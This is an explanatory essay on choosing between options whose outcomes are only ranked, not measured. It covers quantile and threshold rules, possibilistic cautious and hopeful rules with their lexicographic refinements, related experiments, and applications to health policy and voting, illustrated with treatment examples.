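Manski proves that an agent who uses a higher quantile than another accepts the riskier of two gambles whenever the other does. The same is true of an agent who uses a higher threshold. A patient whose threshold is fair or good chooses A, and one whose threshold is outstanding chooses B.

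In expected utility theory, the shape of an agent's utility function represents her caution. The usual comparison of risk applies only to gambles on a numerical quantity, such as money, that have the same average. Labels have no average, so this comparison can't be used for treatments whose outcomes are labels. Manski's definition can compare some of these treatments, but it leaves a pair unranked if their cumulative distributions cross more than once.

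### Good enough results

The threshold rule resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. In the 1950s Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option. He suggested that they classify results as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, consider their options one at a time, and stop at the first satisfactory one.

Manski's agent divides results the same way, but she works out the chance of success for every treatment before taking the one with the highest chance. A satisficer also has to decide what to do when no treatment is sure to succeed, as here. If she will accept a 60% chance of at least a good result, she takes whichever of A and B her doctor mentions first. Simon also expected people to lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when they are easy to find, while Manski's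 threshold is fixed.

The threshold rule is therefore harder for the patient to use than satisficing, because it requires a probability for every treatment. It suits someone who already has a short list of options and good data about them.

### Rostek's axioms

Manski started from the rules and worked out their consequences, whereas Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, started from preferences and used five axioms to determine which ones amount to choosing by a quantile. In her framework, an option gives an outcome for each way the world might be, and the probabilities are not given.

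- Ordering: the agent's preferences between options are complete and transitive.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every option has a pivotal event, on which it yields a single outcome x. Changing what the option yields elsewhere makes no difference to the agent, as long as better outcomes remain at least as good as x and worse ones remain no better than x. A better outcome on the pivotal event makes a better option.
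- Comparative probability: suppose the agent would rather get the better of two prizes if E happens and the worse if F happens than the reverse. Changing what she gets when neither happens never reverses this preference.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent prefers at least one option to another.
- Event continuity: we can divide the possibilities into finitely many events so unlikely that changing the prize on any one of them doesn't undo a preference between two simple bets.

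Rostek proves that, under a technical condition that any finite list of labels meets, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when she ranks options by one fixed quantile. Her preferences determine the quantile uniquely. They also determine her probabilities uniquely, unless the quantile is 0 or 1. At 0 she judges each option by its worst possible result (the maximin rule), and at 1 by its best.

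The second axiom is the most important. For a patient who ranks treatments by their median result, the pivotal event in treatment B is that the result is outstanding. All the other results could become poor without changing her ranking of B. She doesn't need to know the distances between results because the axiom lets her sort the remaining ones into better and worse and then ignore them.

Rostek also reports Christopher Chambers's result that quantiles are essentially the only rules that are purely ordinal and never contradict weak stochastic dominance. His version of ordinality excludes the threshold rule because that rule gives one level a special role. If every result moved up a level while the threshold stayed put, the rule's ranking of two gambles could change. An agent has a reason to reject Chambers's condition if it thinks that being well enough to live at home matters in a way that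 no other level does.

### Results that make no difference

The quantile rule uses only the result at one point in the line of patients, so it ignores large differences elsewhere and can rank two options equally when one plainly dominates the other. At the median, for example, it ranks an outstanding result for certain equal to a 55% chance of an outstanding result and a 45% chance of a poor one. The threshold rule has a similar defect. With the threshold at good, it ranks a 70% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of a poor one equal to a 70% chance of an outstanding result and a 30% chance of a fair one.

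Manski says that too many gambles tie and proposes to break the ties lexicographically. The agent lists several quantiles in order of priority and uses each one only if the earlier ones tie. If the patient looks at the 20th percentile after the median, she prefers the certain outstanding result to the 55% chance. The agent can also list thresholds in order of priority. With four labels, three thresholds are enough to separate any two gambles whose chances differ, since the chances of reaching at least fair, good and outstanding determine the chance of each label. A list of quantiles may need to be much longer. With a full enough list of either kind, the agent always strictly prefers a dominating gamble, and she still needs no numbers for the labels.

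However, these refinements only break ties. Suppose one treatment has a 51% chance of an outstanding result and a 49% chance of a poor one, while another has a 49% chance of an outstanding result and a 51% chance of a good one. The first treatment's median is outstanding and the second's is good, so the patient chooses the first without consulting any other quantile. She accepts a 49% chance of a poor result to raise her chance of an outstanding one by two percentage points. It is hard to imagine a patient who would want this, but every list of quantiles that starts with the median leads to the same choice.

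The quantile rule is also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. In the example, treatment C has a median of fair because exactly half its patients do no better than fair, and one more good result per hundred patients would make its median good. An agent who uses the rule because she distrusts her utilities therefore needs accurate probabilities near her chosen quantile.

### Mixtures and changes of plan

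The quantile rule violates Independence because adding the same risk to two gambles can reverse their ranking. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the hospital can't provide either treatment, in which case the result will be poor. Each original percentage then shrinks by a fifth, after which 20 points are added to the chance of a poor result.

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Outstanding | Median |
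|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on A | 28% | 16% | 56% | 0% | Good |
| Plan on B | 44% | 8% | 4% | 44% | Fair |

The patient who preferred B for its median result now prefers A, although the added risk is the same for both treatments. The preference reverses because the extra poor results change which patient ranks fiftieth. The appeal of certainty, which leads many people to violate Independence, can't explain the reversal because neither treatment offers certainty.

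The threshold rule doesn't have this problem. A's chance of at least a good result falls from 70% to 56% and the other option's from 60% to 48%, so A stays ahead. As Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951, the threshold rule is a special case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 for every result that meets the threshold and 0 for every other result. It therefore satisfies Independence, but it gives a good result and an outstanding one the same utility. Breaking ties with further thresholds distinguishes the two and keeps Independence, but it violates continuity, as did the agent who used an extra dollar only to break ties between equal chances of survival.

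Because her preferences violate Independence, the patient may change her plan. While she waits to hear from the hospital, she plans to take A. If the hospital then says that it can treat her, the one-in-five risk disappears, and she prefers B again. Nothing about A or B has changed, and she knew in advance that this might happen. She might pay a small fee for a binding reservation for A and then wish she could get out of it.

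He, Jiang and Kou (2020), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, study the same difficulty for an investor who wants to maximise a quantile of her wealth at a fixed future date. A plan that is optimal today may not be optimal next month, so they look for strategies that she would never want to abandon, given that she will follow them later. Among strategies in which the amount at risk is a linear function of her wealth at each moment, they find none for quantiles above the median. Below the median, the only one is to invest nothing in risky assets. At the median, she protects a minimum level of wealth and invests the rest. A small change in the quantile can thus turn a moderate investor into one who takes no risk, which makes it harder to treat the quantile as a measure of her attitude to risk.

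De Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, avoid such reversals by applying the quantile one period at a time, working backwards. The patient first asks what she would choose if the hospital could treat her, and picks B, which has a median of "outstanding". She then treats her present situation as an 80% chance of "outstanding" and a 20% chance of "poor", which also has a median of "outstanding". So she plans on B from the start and never changes her mind.

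But her valuation is now misleading, because the plan has only a 44% chance of an outstanding result. This method can also favour gambles with worse overall chances. Suppose she has a 60% chance of reaching a second stage, which then offers a 60% chance of an outstanding result, and failure at either stage gives a poor result. If she takes the median one stage at a time, it is outstanding at both stages, although her overall chance of an outstanding result is only 36%. A single-stage gamble with a 49% chance of an outstanding result, and a poor result otherwise, has a median of poor. She would therefore choose the 36% chance over the 49% chance only because it comes in two stages.

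### Which quantile, and which threshold

Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to treat the median as neutral between caution and boldness. A defender of the quantile rule can fairly reply that the choice of quantile is a matter of taste, like the curvature of a utility function, so the patient has no fact to discover. But she still faces a demanding question, because instead of deciding how much better "outstanding" is than "good", she has to decide whether to judge her treatment by the twentieth patient or the fiftieth.

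The new question may be easier because it doesn't require a precise answer. Any quantile above 10% and up to 40% favours A, and any quantile above 45% favours B. Still, it isn't obvious why someone should have a settled answer to it. A patient who would choose A at the 40th percentile and B at the 46th may reasonably doubt that her health should depend on that difference.

There is sometimes a good reason to choose a particular threshold. A patient may need a result that lets her return to work, or a student may need a certain grade to stay on a course. When no such need separates one label from the next, the threshold is as arbitrary as the quantile, and small differences in where doctors draw the line between fair and good could change the decision.

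Professional practice has some precedents but gives little guidance. Banks report value at risk, which is a low quantile of an investment's returns, typically the 1st or 5th percentile. Oil companies describe a well by the production levels that it has a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of exceeding. Rostek notes, however, that firms usually maximise an average and use value at risk as a limit on what they may do. She also warns against the quantile rule wherever the spread of outcomes matters, because it does not reward diversification.

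### An experiment on quantile choice

de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, tested how many people choose this way. In February and March 2020, 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The safer gamble paid $6 or $10. The riskier one paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices, and $2 or $24 in the other half. The chance of the lower prize in each gamble ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, so each half covered all 121 combinations.

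The researchers fitted two models to each student's choices: the quantile rule, with the quantile as a free parameter, and expected utility with u(x) = x^γ, where a γ below 1 indicates caution. The quantile rule correctly predicted more choices for 19 to 25 of the 61 students, depending on a detail of the scoring, and expected utility did so for 35 to 40. The average estimated quantile was 0.42, slightly more cautious than the median.

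Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 gives a sharper test, because it doesn't change the order of the prizes and so shouldn't affect a quantile chooser. The students as a group took the riskier gamble more often when it paid $24, but the increase was smaller than expected utility with a constant γ would predict. That fits a mixture of quantile and expected-utility choosers, but students who gave little attention to the top prize would produce the same pattern.

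In the second part, the students chose one of six rules in each of eight rounds, and a computer followed it on their behalf. Three rules maximised the average of the earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three, the quantile rules, maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Students chose a quantile rule between 38% and 56% of the time, depending on the round. The most popular rules were the plain average and the median (the 50% rule).

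Of the 61 students, 19 chose quantile rules in at least five of the eight rounds, and 29 chose averaging rules that often. These figures are weak evidence, because someone who picked rules at random would choose quantile rules that often about 36% of the time. Ten students chose quantile rules in at least seven rounds and twelve chose averaging rules that often, which is stronger evidence because random picking would put only about two students in each group. So some people do seem to favour quantiles consistently, about one in six by the stricter count.

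De Castro and colleagues estimated that the quantile model better describes 30–50% of people, and the 2022 journal version puts the share at 32–55%. They acknowledge that a more flexible utility function might have done better against the quantile rule. In a later portfolio experiment, De Castro, Galvao and Kim found that quantiles predicted choices better when people could easily see how the gambles differed, and that a model based on averages and variances did better when they couldn't. All of these experiments used money, which people can average, so they don't show how people choose when outcomes are described only by labels.

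### Quantiles across people

The same arithmetic applies when the percentages describe people instead of chances. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2025) propose judging health policies by a quantile of welfare across the population. Health economists usually compare averages, and Britain's National Health Service relies on them when it decides which treatments to fund. A planner who dislikes inequality would use a low quantile, and in the extreme case would judge a policy by its effect on the worst-off person.

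Comparing people's welfare requires a common standard, which can be ordinal. Manski and Mullahy use years of full health. If someone finds a future in poor health better than four years of full health but worse than five, her welfare in that future lies between 4 and 5. This assumes that five years of full health give everyone the same level of welfare, but not that the fifth year adds as much as the fourth.

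The November 2026 revision of the paper applies the idea to a British survey in which 1,200 people each valued ten states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Two of the states have the same average value but different quantiles.

| State of health | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to walk about or to wash and dress; moderate problems otherwise | 0.228 | 0 or below | 0.45–0.55 | 0.65–0.75 |
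| Unable to wash and dress; severe pain; moderate trouble walking and moderate anxiety; usual activities unaffected | 0.228 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.50–0.60 |

The two states are equally bad when judged by the average. The second is worse when judged by the median or the upper quartile, but the first is worse when judged by the lower quartile, because at least a quarter of respondents considered it no better than death. The choice of quantile therefore matters for policy, and Manski and Mullahy leave it to the decision-maker.

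Like the quantile rule, their proposal ignores changes that leave the chosen quantile the same, which seems more troubling when those changes affect people. If a planner looks at the median of the whole population, a cure for a rare disease has no value unless it moves someone past the median. An average counts every patient the cure helps. The planner could look only at people with the disease, but would then need another way to compare them with everyone else.

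Voting theory also has a median rule. In majority judgment, described in Balinski and Laraki's *Majority judgment* (2010), voters give each candidate a grade such as good or poor, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with a further rule for ties. A candidate's median doesn't depend on who else is standing, as long as voters don't change their grades. Methods that combine rankings lack this advantage. Balinski and Laraki's *Judge* describes the 1997 European figure skating championships, where the skaters in second and third place swapped positions after another man skated and finished sixth. The median also limits the effect of exaggeration, since a voter who already grades a candidate above the median can't raise the median by giving a higher grade. But if the treatments were candidates and the percentages were vote shares, B would win with a median of outstanding, even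 though 30% of voters graded it poor and only 10% graded A poor.

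## Choosing when likelihood is also only ranked

The patient with three treatments knew the chance of every result. Suppose instead that her illness is new and nobody has run a trial. Her doctor thinks she is more likely to have a common strain than a rare one, but can't put a percentage on either. The doctor does know how each treatment would turn out with each strain.

### Judging by the worst result

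The simplest rule for this patient is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed. She chooses the treatment whose worst possible result is best. She needs no probabilities and no distances between labels.

Maximin can let one remote disaster decide the choice. Suppose one treatment has an outstanding result with the common strain and a poor result with the rare one, while another has a fair result with both. Maximin picks the second treatment, however unlikely the rare strain is. If the patient avoids this by leaving the rare strain off her list of possibilities, it has no influence at all. If she lists every possibility, the treatments all tie, because almost any treatment could conceivably go badly and so every worst result is poor.

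### Letting plausibility limit what a state can do

In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade (1995) soften maximin by giving less weight to less plausible states. They use one ordered scale to rate both how good results are and how plausible states are. Our four labels can be numbered 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) and 3 (outstanding). For states, 3 means fully plausible and 0 means impossible. At least one state must be at level 3, and several can be, because the levels don't have to add up to a fixed total.

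There is a cautious rule and a hopeful one. If π(s) is the plausibility of state s, they value an option as follows.

Cautious value = the minimum over all states s of max(3 − π(s), label in s)

Hopeful value = the maximum over all states s of min(π(s), label in s)

The subtraction only reverses the scale, so 3 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 1. The cautious rule raises any label below the reversed plausibility of its state to that value, then takes the worst result, as maximin does. A poor result in a state at level 1 therefore counts as a 2. The hopeful rule lowers any label above the plausibility of its state to that value, then takes the best result, so an outstanding result in a state at level 1 counts only as a 1.

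The next table applies both rules to the treatment that is outstanding with the common strain and poor with the rare one. The common strain is fully plausible throughout. A guaranteed fair result has a value of 1 under both rules.

| Plausibility of the rare strain | Cautious value | Hopeful value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

A cautious patient chooses this treatment over the fair result if the rare strain is at level 0 or 1, is indifferent at level 2, and chooses the fair result at level 3. A hopeful patient chooses the treatment in every row. When every state is fully plausible, the cautious rule is the same as maximin.

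Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (1998), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, show that both rules belong to a family in which the value of an option is a kind of median. For an option with two possible results, this is the middle of three levels: the value of the better result, the value of the worse result, and the agent's confidence of getting the better one. In their example, a driver chooses a road to a meeting. If she is confident enough that there is no traffic jam, she values the road as if the delay will certainly be small. If she has no confidence, she values it as if she will certainly be stuck. In between, the road's value equals her level of confidence.

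These rules lead to some odd attitudes. Suppose the prize in a lottery is a trip to the seaside, and the organisers replace it with a trip to the mountains, which you like less. You must either be indifferent to the change or find the new lottery exactly as good as the mountain trip. An expected utility maximiser who might win or lose would think the new lottery worse than both the old lottery and the mountain trip. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin explain the difference by saying that someone who averages utilities acts as if she faced the problem repeatedly, whereas their framework is meant for decisions made once. But someone who buys a single ticket also has a reason to prefer the better prize.

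### Options that the rules cannot separate

Suppose the common strain is at level 3 and the rare strain is at level 1. Treatments D and E both have a good result with the common strain.

| | Common strain (3) | Rare strain (1) | Cautious value | Hopeful value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment D | Good (2) | Poor (0) | min(2, 2) = 2 | max(2, 0) = 2 |
| Treatment E | Good (2) | Outstanding (3) | min(2, 3) = 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 |

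Treatment E is never worse than D and is better if the patient has the rare strain, yet each rule values them equally. The cautious rule raises D's poor result to 2, so it counts as no worse than the good result the patient gets with the common strain. The hopeful rule lowers E's outstanding result to 1, which is too low to raise E's value above that of the good result. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019) call this the drowning effect in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*.

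Both rules rank every pair of options, so the patient would be exactly indifferent between D and E rather than have a preferential gap. She would also violate the Sure-Thing Principle, under which she should ignore the common strain when both treatments do equally well with it. If both had an outstanding result with the common strain, E would have a value of 3 and D a value of 2 under the cautious rule.

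The effect arises because a minimum or maximum keeps one level and discards the rest, while a sum depends on all of them. With four levels, every option also gets one of only four values, so ties are bound to be common.

### Lexicographic repairs

We can avoid these ties by also comparing the levels that the minimum and maximum discard. For each option, the refined hopeful rule pairs each state's plausibility with the label of the option's result in that state. We compare two pairs by their lower levels and, if these are equal, by their higher ones. We then list each option's pairs from best to worst and choose the option with the better pair at the first place where the lists differ.

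Treatment D has the pairs (3, 2) and (1, 0), and treatment E has (3, 2) and (1, 3). Their best pairs are the same, so we compare the next pairs. The lower level there is 0 for D and 1 for E, so E ranks higher.

The refined cautious rule uses reversed plausibilities, which gives D the pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0), and E the pairs (0, 2) and (2, 3). This time we start with each option's worst pair and compare pairs by their higher levels first. D and E tie on their worst pairs, which both have levels 2 and 0. In the remaining pairs, E's higher level is 3 and D's is 2, so E wins again.

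Neither refined rule reverses a strict ranking by the original rule. Both rank one option above another whenever the first is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state.

### The return to expected utility

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, refined ordinal rules to meet this last requirement and found that the refined rules are a special kind of expected utility. These rules rank options exactly as expected utility does if we replace the levels with numbers that are far enough apart. The following utilities work for any problem with fewer than ten states.

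| | Poor | Fair | Good | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined hopeful rule | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refined cautious rule | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9999999 |

We convert plausibilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to weights of 0.0000001, 0.001, 0.1 and 1, then divide each weight by the total to get probabilities. The rare strain has a probability of about 0.001. With the hopeful utilities, treatment D has an expected utility of about 0.0999 and E about 0.1009. With the cautious utilities, D has about 0.998 and E about 0.999.

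The wide spacing makes the sum behave like a lexicographic comparison. One contribution from a higher level is larger than all lower-level contributions combined, so the lower ones matter only when the higher ones are equal.

The patient has avoided numbers in the sense that she doesn't have to choose them, because other widely spaced numbers give the same ranking. For example, changing 0.1 to 0.08 in both the hopeful row and the weights leaves the ranking unchanged. Fargier and Sabbadin hold that these utilities remain qualitative, since we can make the whole comparison by sorting levels.

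But she still takes a view about the steps between labels. Suppose three strains are equally plausible. Under the refined hopeful rule, she chooses a treatment that is outstanding with one strain and poor with the other two over a guaranteed good result, because a third of 1 is more than 0.1. Under the refined cautious rule, she chooses a guaranteed fair result over a treatment that is outstanding with two strains and poor with the third, because 0.9 is more than two thirds. With evenly spaced utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, she would make the opposite choice in both cases. The labels give no reason to use the hopeful or the cautious spacing instead of the even one. A patient who gives up exact utilities because she doesn't know how the steps compare therefore acts as if some steps were enormously larger than others.

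The refined rules also depend on how finely we divide the states. Suppose treatment F is outstanding against the common strain and poor against the rare one, treatment G is the reverse, and both strains are fully plausible. The treatments then tie. If doctors now distinguish two variants of the rare strain, both fully plausible, G has two outstanding results and F has one, so G wins, even though nobody has learned that the rare strain is more likely than they thought. The original rules avoid this because repeating a level doesn't change a minimum or a maximum. Deleting repeated pairs would fix the refined rules too, but it would bring back some of the drowning and lose the connection with expected utility, as Ben Amor and colleagues point out about a rule that merges duplicates.

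### Where the shared scale comes from

All of these rules compare labels with plausibilities. It isn't obvious what it means for a good result to be "higher" than the plausibility of a rare strain, but the choice can depend on it. Fargier and Perny (1999) give an example in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, which we restate with our labels. On their scale from 0 to 1, the common strain has a plausibility of 1 and the rare one 0.5. Treatment H is outstanding with the common strain and poor with the rare one, while treatment J is good with the common strain and fair with the rare one.

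| Levels for poor, fair, good, outstanding | Cautious value of H | Cautious value of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both rows have the same rankings of results and strains. They differ only in whether the labels are below or above 0.5, and this reverses the choice between H and J. Averaging labels fails because it also uses information that the rankings don't contain.

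The agent can supply the missing information by comparing certain results with uncertain ones. For example, we can ask the patient whether she prefers a good result for certain or a treatment that is outstanding if she has the common strain and poor otherwise. If she is indifferent, a good result is at the same level as her confidence that she has the common strain. This is the standard gamble with strains instead of lottery tickets, and it is easier because there are only a few levels to choose from. But Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin derive their scale from preferences that rank every pair of options, so a patient with gaps in her preferences may not be able to answer.

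### Doing without it leads to voting cycles

We could compare two options by finding the states in which each gives the better result, then prefer the option whose set of states is more likely. This rule only requires us to rank results against other results, and sets of states against other sets of states by likelihood.

In *Qualitative decision theory*, Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade (2002) find that this approach conflicts with a probabilistic view of uncertainty. The conflict arises with three equally likely states and three options that assign the same results to those states in rotated order.

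| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Outstanding | Good | Fair |
| Option 2 | Good | Fair | Outstanding |
| Option 3 | Fair | Outstanding | Good |

Option 1 is better than Option 2 in States 1 and 2, so it does better with a probability of two thirds. Likewise, Option 2 is better than Option 3 in States 1 and 3, and Option 3 is better than Option 1 in States 2 and 3. The agent therefore prefers Option 1 to Option 2, Option 2 to Option 3, and Option 3 to Option 1. The would-be lawyer faced the same voting cycle when she followed the majority of her values, with values in place of states. Each of the three preferences is also hard to defend, because every option gives the same chance of each result.

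Suppose the agent's choice between two options depends only on which has the better result in each state, at least three results differ in value, and her strict preferences are transitive. Fargier and Perny prove that, under a few further conditions, there must then be a privileged group of states. She prefers an option that is better in every state of this group, whatever happens in the other states. If each option is better in some state of the group, she has no strict preference between them. Social choice theorists call the corresponding voting system an oligarchy.

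If she must also rank every pair of options transitively, the group shrinks to a single dictatorial state. A second state matters only if the two options are equally good in the first, a third only if they are also equally good in the second, and so on down a strict order. In the example with three options, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have this structure and produce no cycle. But very few beliefs have this structure, and someone who thinks two states are equally likely can't hold such beliefs.

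The view of uncertainty that avoids the cycle is the one behind Dubois and Prade's rules, which treats a set of states as exactly as plausible as its most plausible member. Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade trace this view to the philosopher David Lewis and note that it is common in research on default reasoning, where we draw conclusions such as "this bird can fly" that new information may overturn. When all three states are fully plausible, the states in which Option 1 beats Option 2 are together no more plausible than the state in which it loses. The agent then has no strict preference between any of the options, so there is no cycle. Dubois, Fargier and Perny, in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, add that two further conditions, unanimity and anonymity, force an agent to use a measure of this kind.

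The rule sometimes produces overconfident preferences and sometimes produces too few to be useful. Suppose one treatment is outstanding with a fully plausible strain and poor with five slightly less plausible ones, while another is good with the first strain and outstanding with the other five. The agent prefers the first treatment because the most plausible strain outweighs all the others, even though the treatments are only one level apart there. If all the strains are fully plausible, the agent strictly prefers one treatment to another only if it is at least as good with every strain. In their survey of the field, *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier find similar defects and also find that rules using a shared scale are coarse.

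Some of these missing preferences look like gaps in the ranking rather than ties. Suppose two states are both fully plausible. X gives a good result in the first and a fair one in the second, while Y gives the reverse. The agent prefers neither. Raising X's first result to outstanding improves X, but she still doesn't prefer it to Y, because each option does better in one fully plausible state. This is the pattern of the small-improvement argument, even though every result can be compared with every other.

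Fargier and Perny suggest a more promising approach, in which the levels matter and not just the winner in each state. The agent could use versions of the threshold rule or stochastic dominance that need only a ranking of sets of states by likelihood. Both are transitive if that ranking is, both treat the three rotating options alike, and neither needs a shared scale. Dominance still leaves many pairs unranked and the threshold rule still produces ties, but those seem smaller defects than letting one state determine the choice regardless of the others.

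### Paired levels

Giang and Shenoy (2001), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, keep the shared scale but object to separate rules for cautious and hopeful people. Suppose an option could lead to the best or the worst result, and both are fully plausible. The cautious rule ranks this option equal to getting the worst result for certain, and the hopeful rule ranks it equal to getting the best. Giang and Shenoy find both rankings unreasonable, and ask how someone who isn't sure whether she is an optimist or a pessimist should choose a rule.

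They replace each single level with a pair of numbers that describes a simple option the agent finds equally good. The first number is the plausibility of the best result in that simple option, and the second is the plausibility of the worst. At least one of the two must be 3, the top of our scale, so the possible values from best to worst are (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 3). An option whose best and worst results are both fully plausible has the middle value, (3, 3). The cautious rule uses only the better half of this scale and the hopeful rule only the worse half, which is why each ranks so many different options as equal.

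To value an option, we cap both numbers in each result's pair at the plausibility of its state, then take the highest first number and the highest second number. If a good result is worth (3, 1), treatments D and E both have the value (3, 1), so the paired scale doesn't fix the drowning effect. Weng (2005), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, explains why by counting. With four results and four levels of plausibility, there are 175 different options of this kind but only seven values. Weng's version uses sorted lists of levels instead of single levels, and distinguishes between many more options.

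### Utilities that swamp one another

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* starts instead with ordinary numerical probabilities and with utilities that may be infinite or infinitely small. The agent calculates expected utility as usual but counts one positive total, x, as larger than another, y, only if the difference is a noticeable fraction of x, meaning that (x − y)/x is at least some ordinary positive number.

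Lehmann compares two lotteries that give you the same chance of winning a week in Hawaii. If you lose, the first gives you nothing and the second gives you a free magazine. If Hawaii is infinitely better than the magazine, the magazine adds only an infinitely small fraction to the total, so you are indifferent between the lotteries. This indifference violates Independence, but Lehmann thinks a buyer who has only the big prize in mind needn't be irrational.

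The theory also allows a patient to prefer surgery to dying within weeks, however small the chance that surgery gives her a long and happy life, even if she would rather live those weeks than die on the operating table. This preference violates continuity. A form of maximin is also a special case of the theory. If each result is infinitely worse than the next better one, the agent prefers the gamble whose worst possible result is better or, if the worst results are the same, the gamble in which that result is less likely.

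The lexicographic preferences discussed earlier use small advantages to break ties, but Lehmann's theory ignores small advantages. The theory therefore lets the agent take the lottery without the magazine, although the other lottery is never worse and might be better. Treatments D and E posed the same problem. Lehmann can at least explain the tie by what the agent values, since one prize is infinitely more important to her than the other. The patient had no such attitude to poor and outstanding results.

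### Plans with several steps

Plans that involve several choices create more ties. In an example from Ben Amor and colleagues, the owner of a startup repeatedly chooses between saving money and advertising. Two plans both begin with advertising and differ only in what she does if the company becomes rich but stays unknown. If she advertises again, the result is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she saves, the result could be 0.3, though the plausibility of that is only 0.2. The cautious and hopeful rules both value each plan at 0.5.

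Comparing the final results lexicographically isn't enough to separate all such plans. The usual method treats a sequence of events as only as plausible as its least plausible step, so it ignores the plausibility of the other steps. For example, suppose a patient recovers fully unless a complication sets in, which has a plausibility of 1. In one case the complication is always fatal. In another, death from the complication has a plausibility of 2, while full recovery remains fully plausible. The usual method can't distinguish the two cases because it gives death a plausibility of 1 in both, although the second is clearly better. Weng's refined rule and Ben Amor and colleagues' rules avoid this by keeping the plausibility of every step.

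The refined rules have an important advantage over the quantile rule here. Replacing one continuation of a plan with a better one makes the whole plan better, so the agent can work backwards from the last choice and won't later want to abandon her plan. Under the basic cautious and hopeful rules, a better continuation never makes the plan worse but may make no difference.

Ben Amor and colleagues used randomly generated problems to test how much the refinements matter. In decision trees with two to seven stages, at most 82% of the plans that were best by the basic rules were also best by the refined ones, and the share fell as the trees grew longer. In a more compact kind of problem, where different paths can lead to the same situation, the share never exceeded 60% for the hopeful rule. Because these problems were artificial and their levels random, the figures don't show how often a real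 patient or business owner would face plans that tie under the basic rules.

They also tried replacing the levels with widely spaced numbers and maximising expected utility. In theory this gives exactly the same plans as the refined rules, but it did so less than 80% of the time because the numbers became too small for the computer to handle accurately. Even in a small two-stage example, a level of 0.1 had to become 10⁻⁹¹. Sorting the levels directly avoids the rounding errors, but in the more compact problems the lists grow exponentially with the number of stages. Keeping only the 100 most important paths at each point was much faster and still found a best plan at least 70% of the time.
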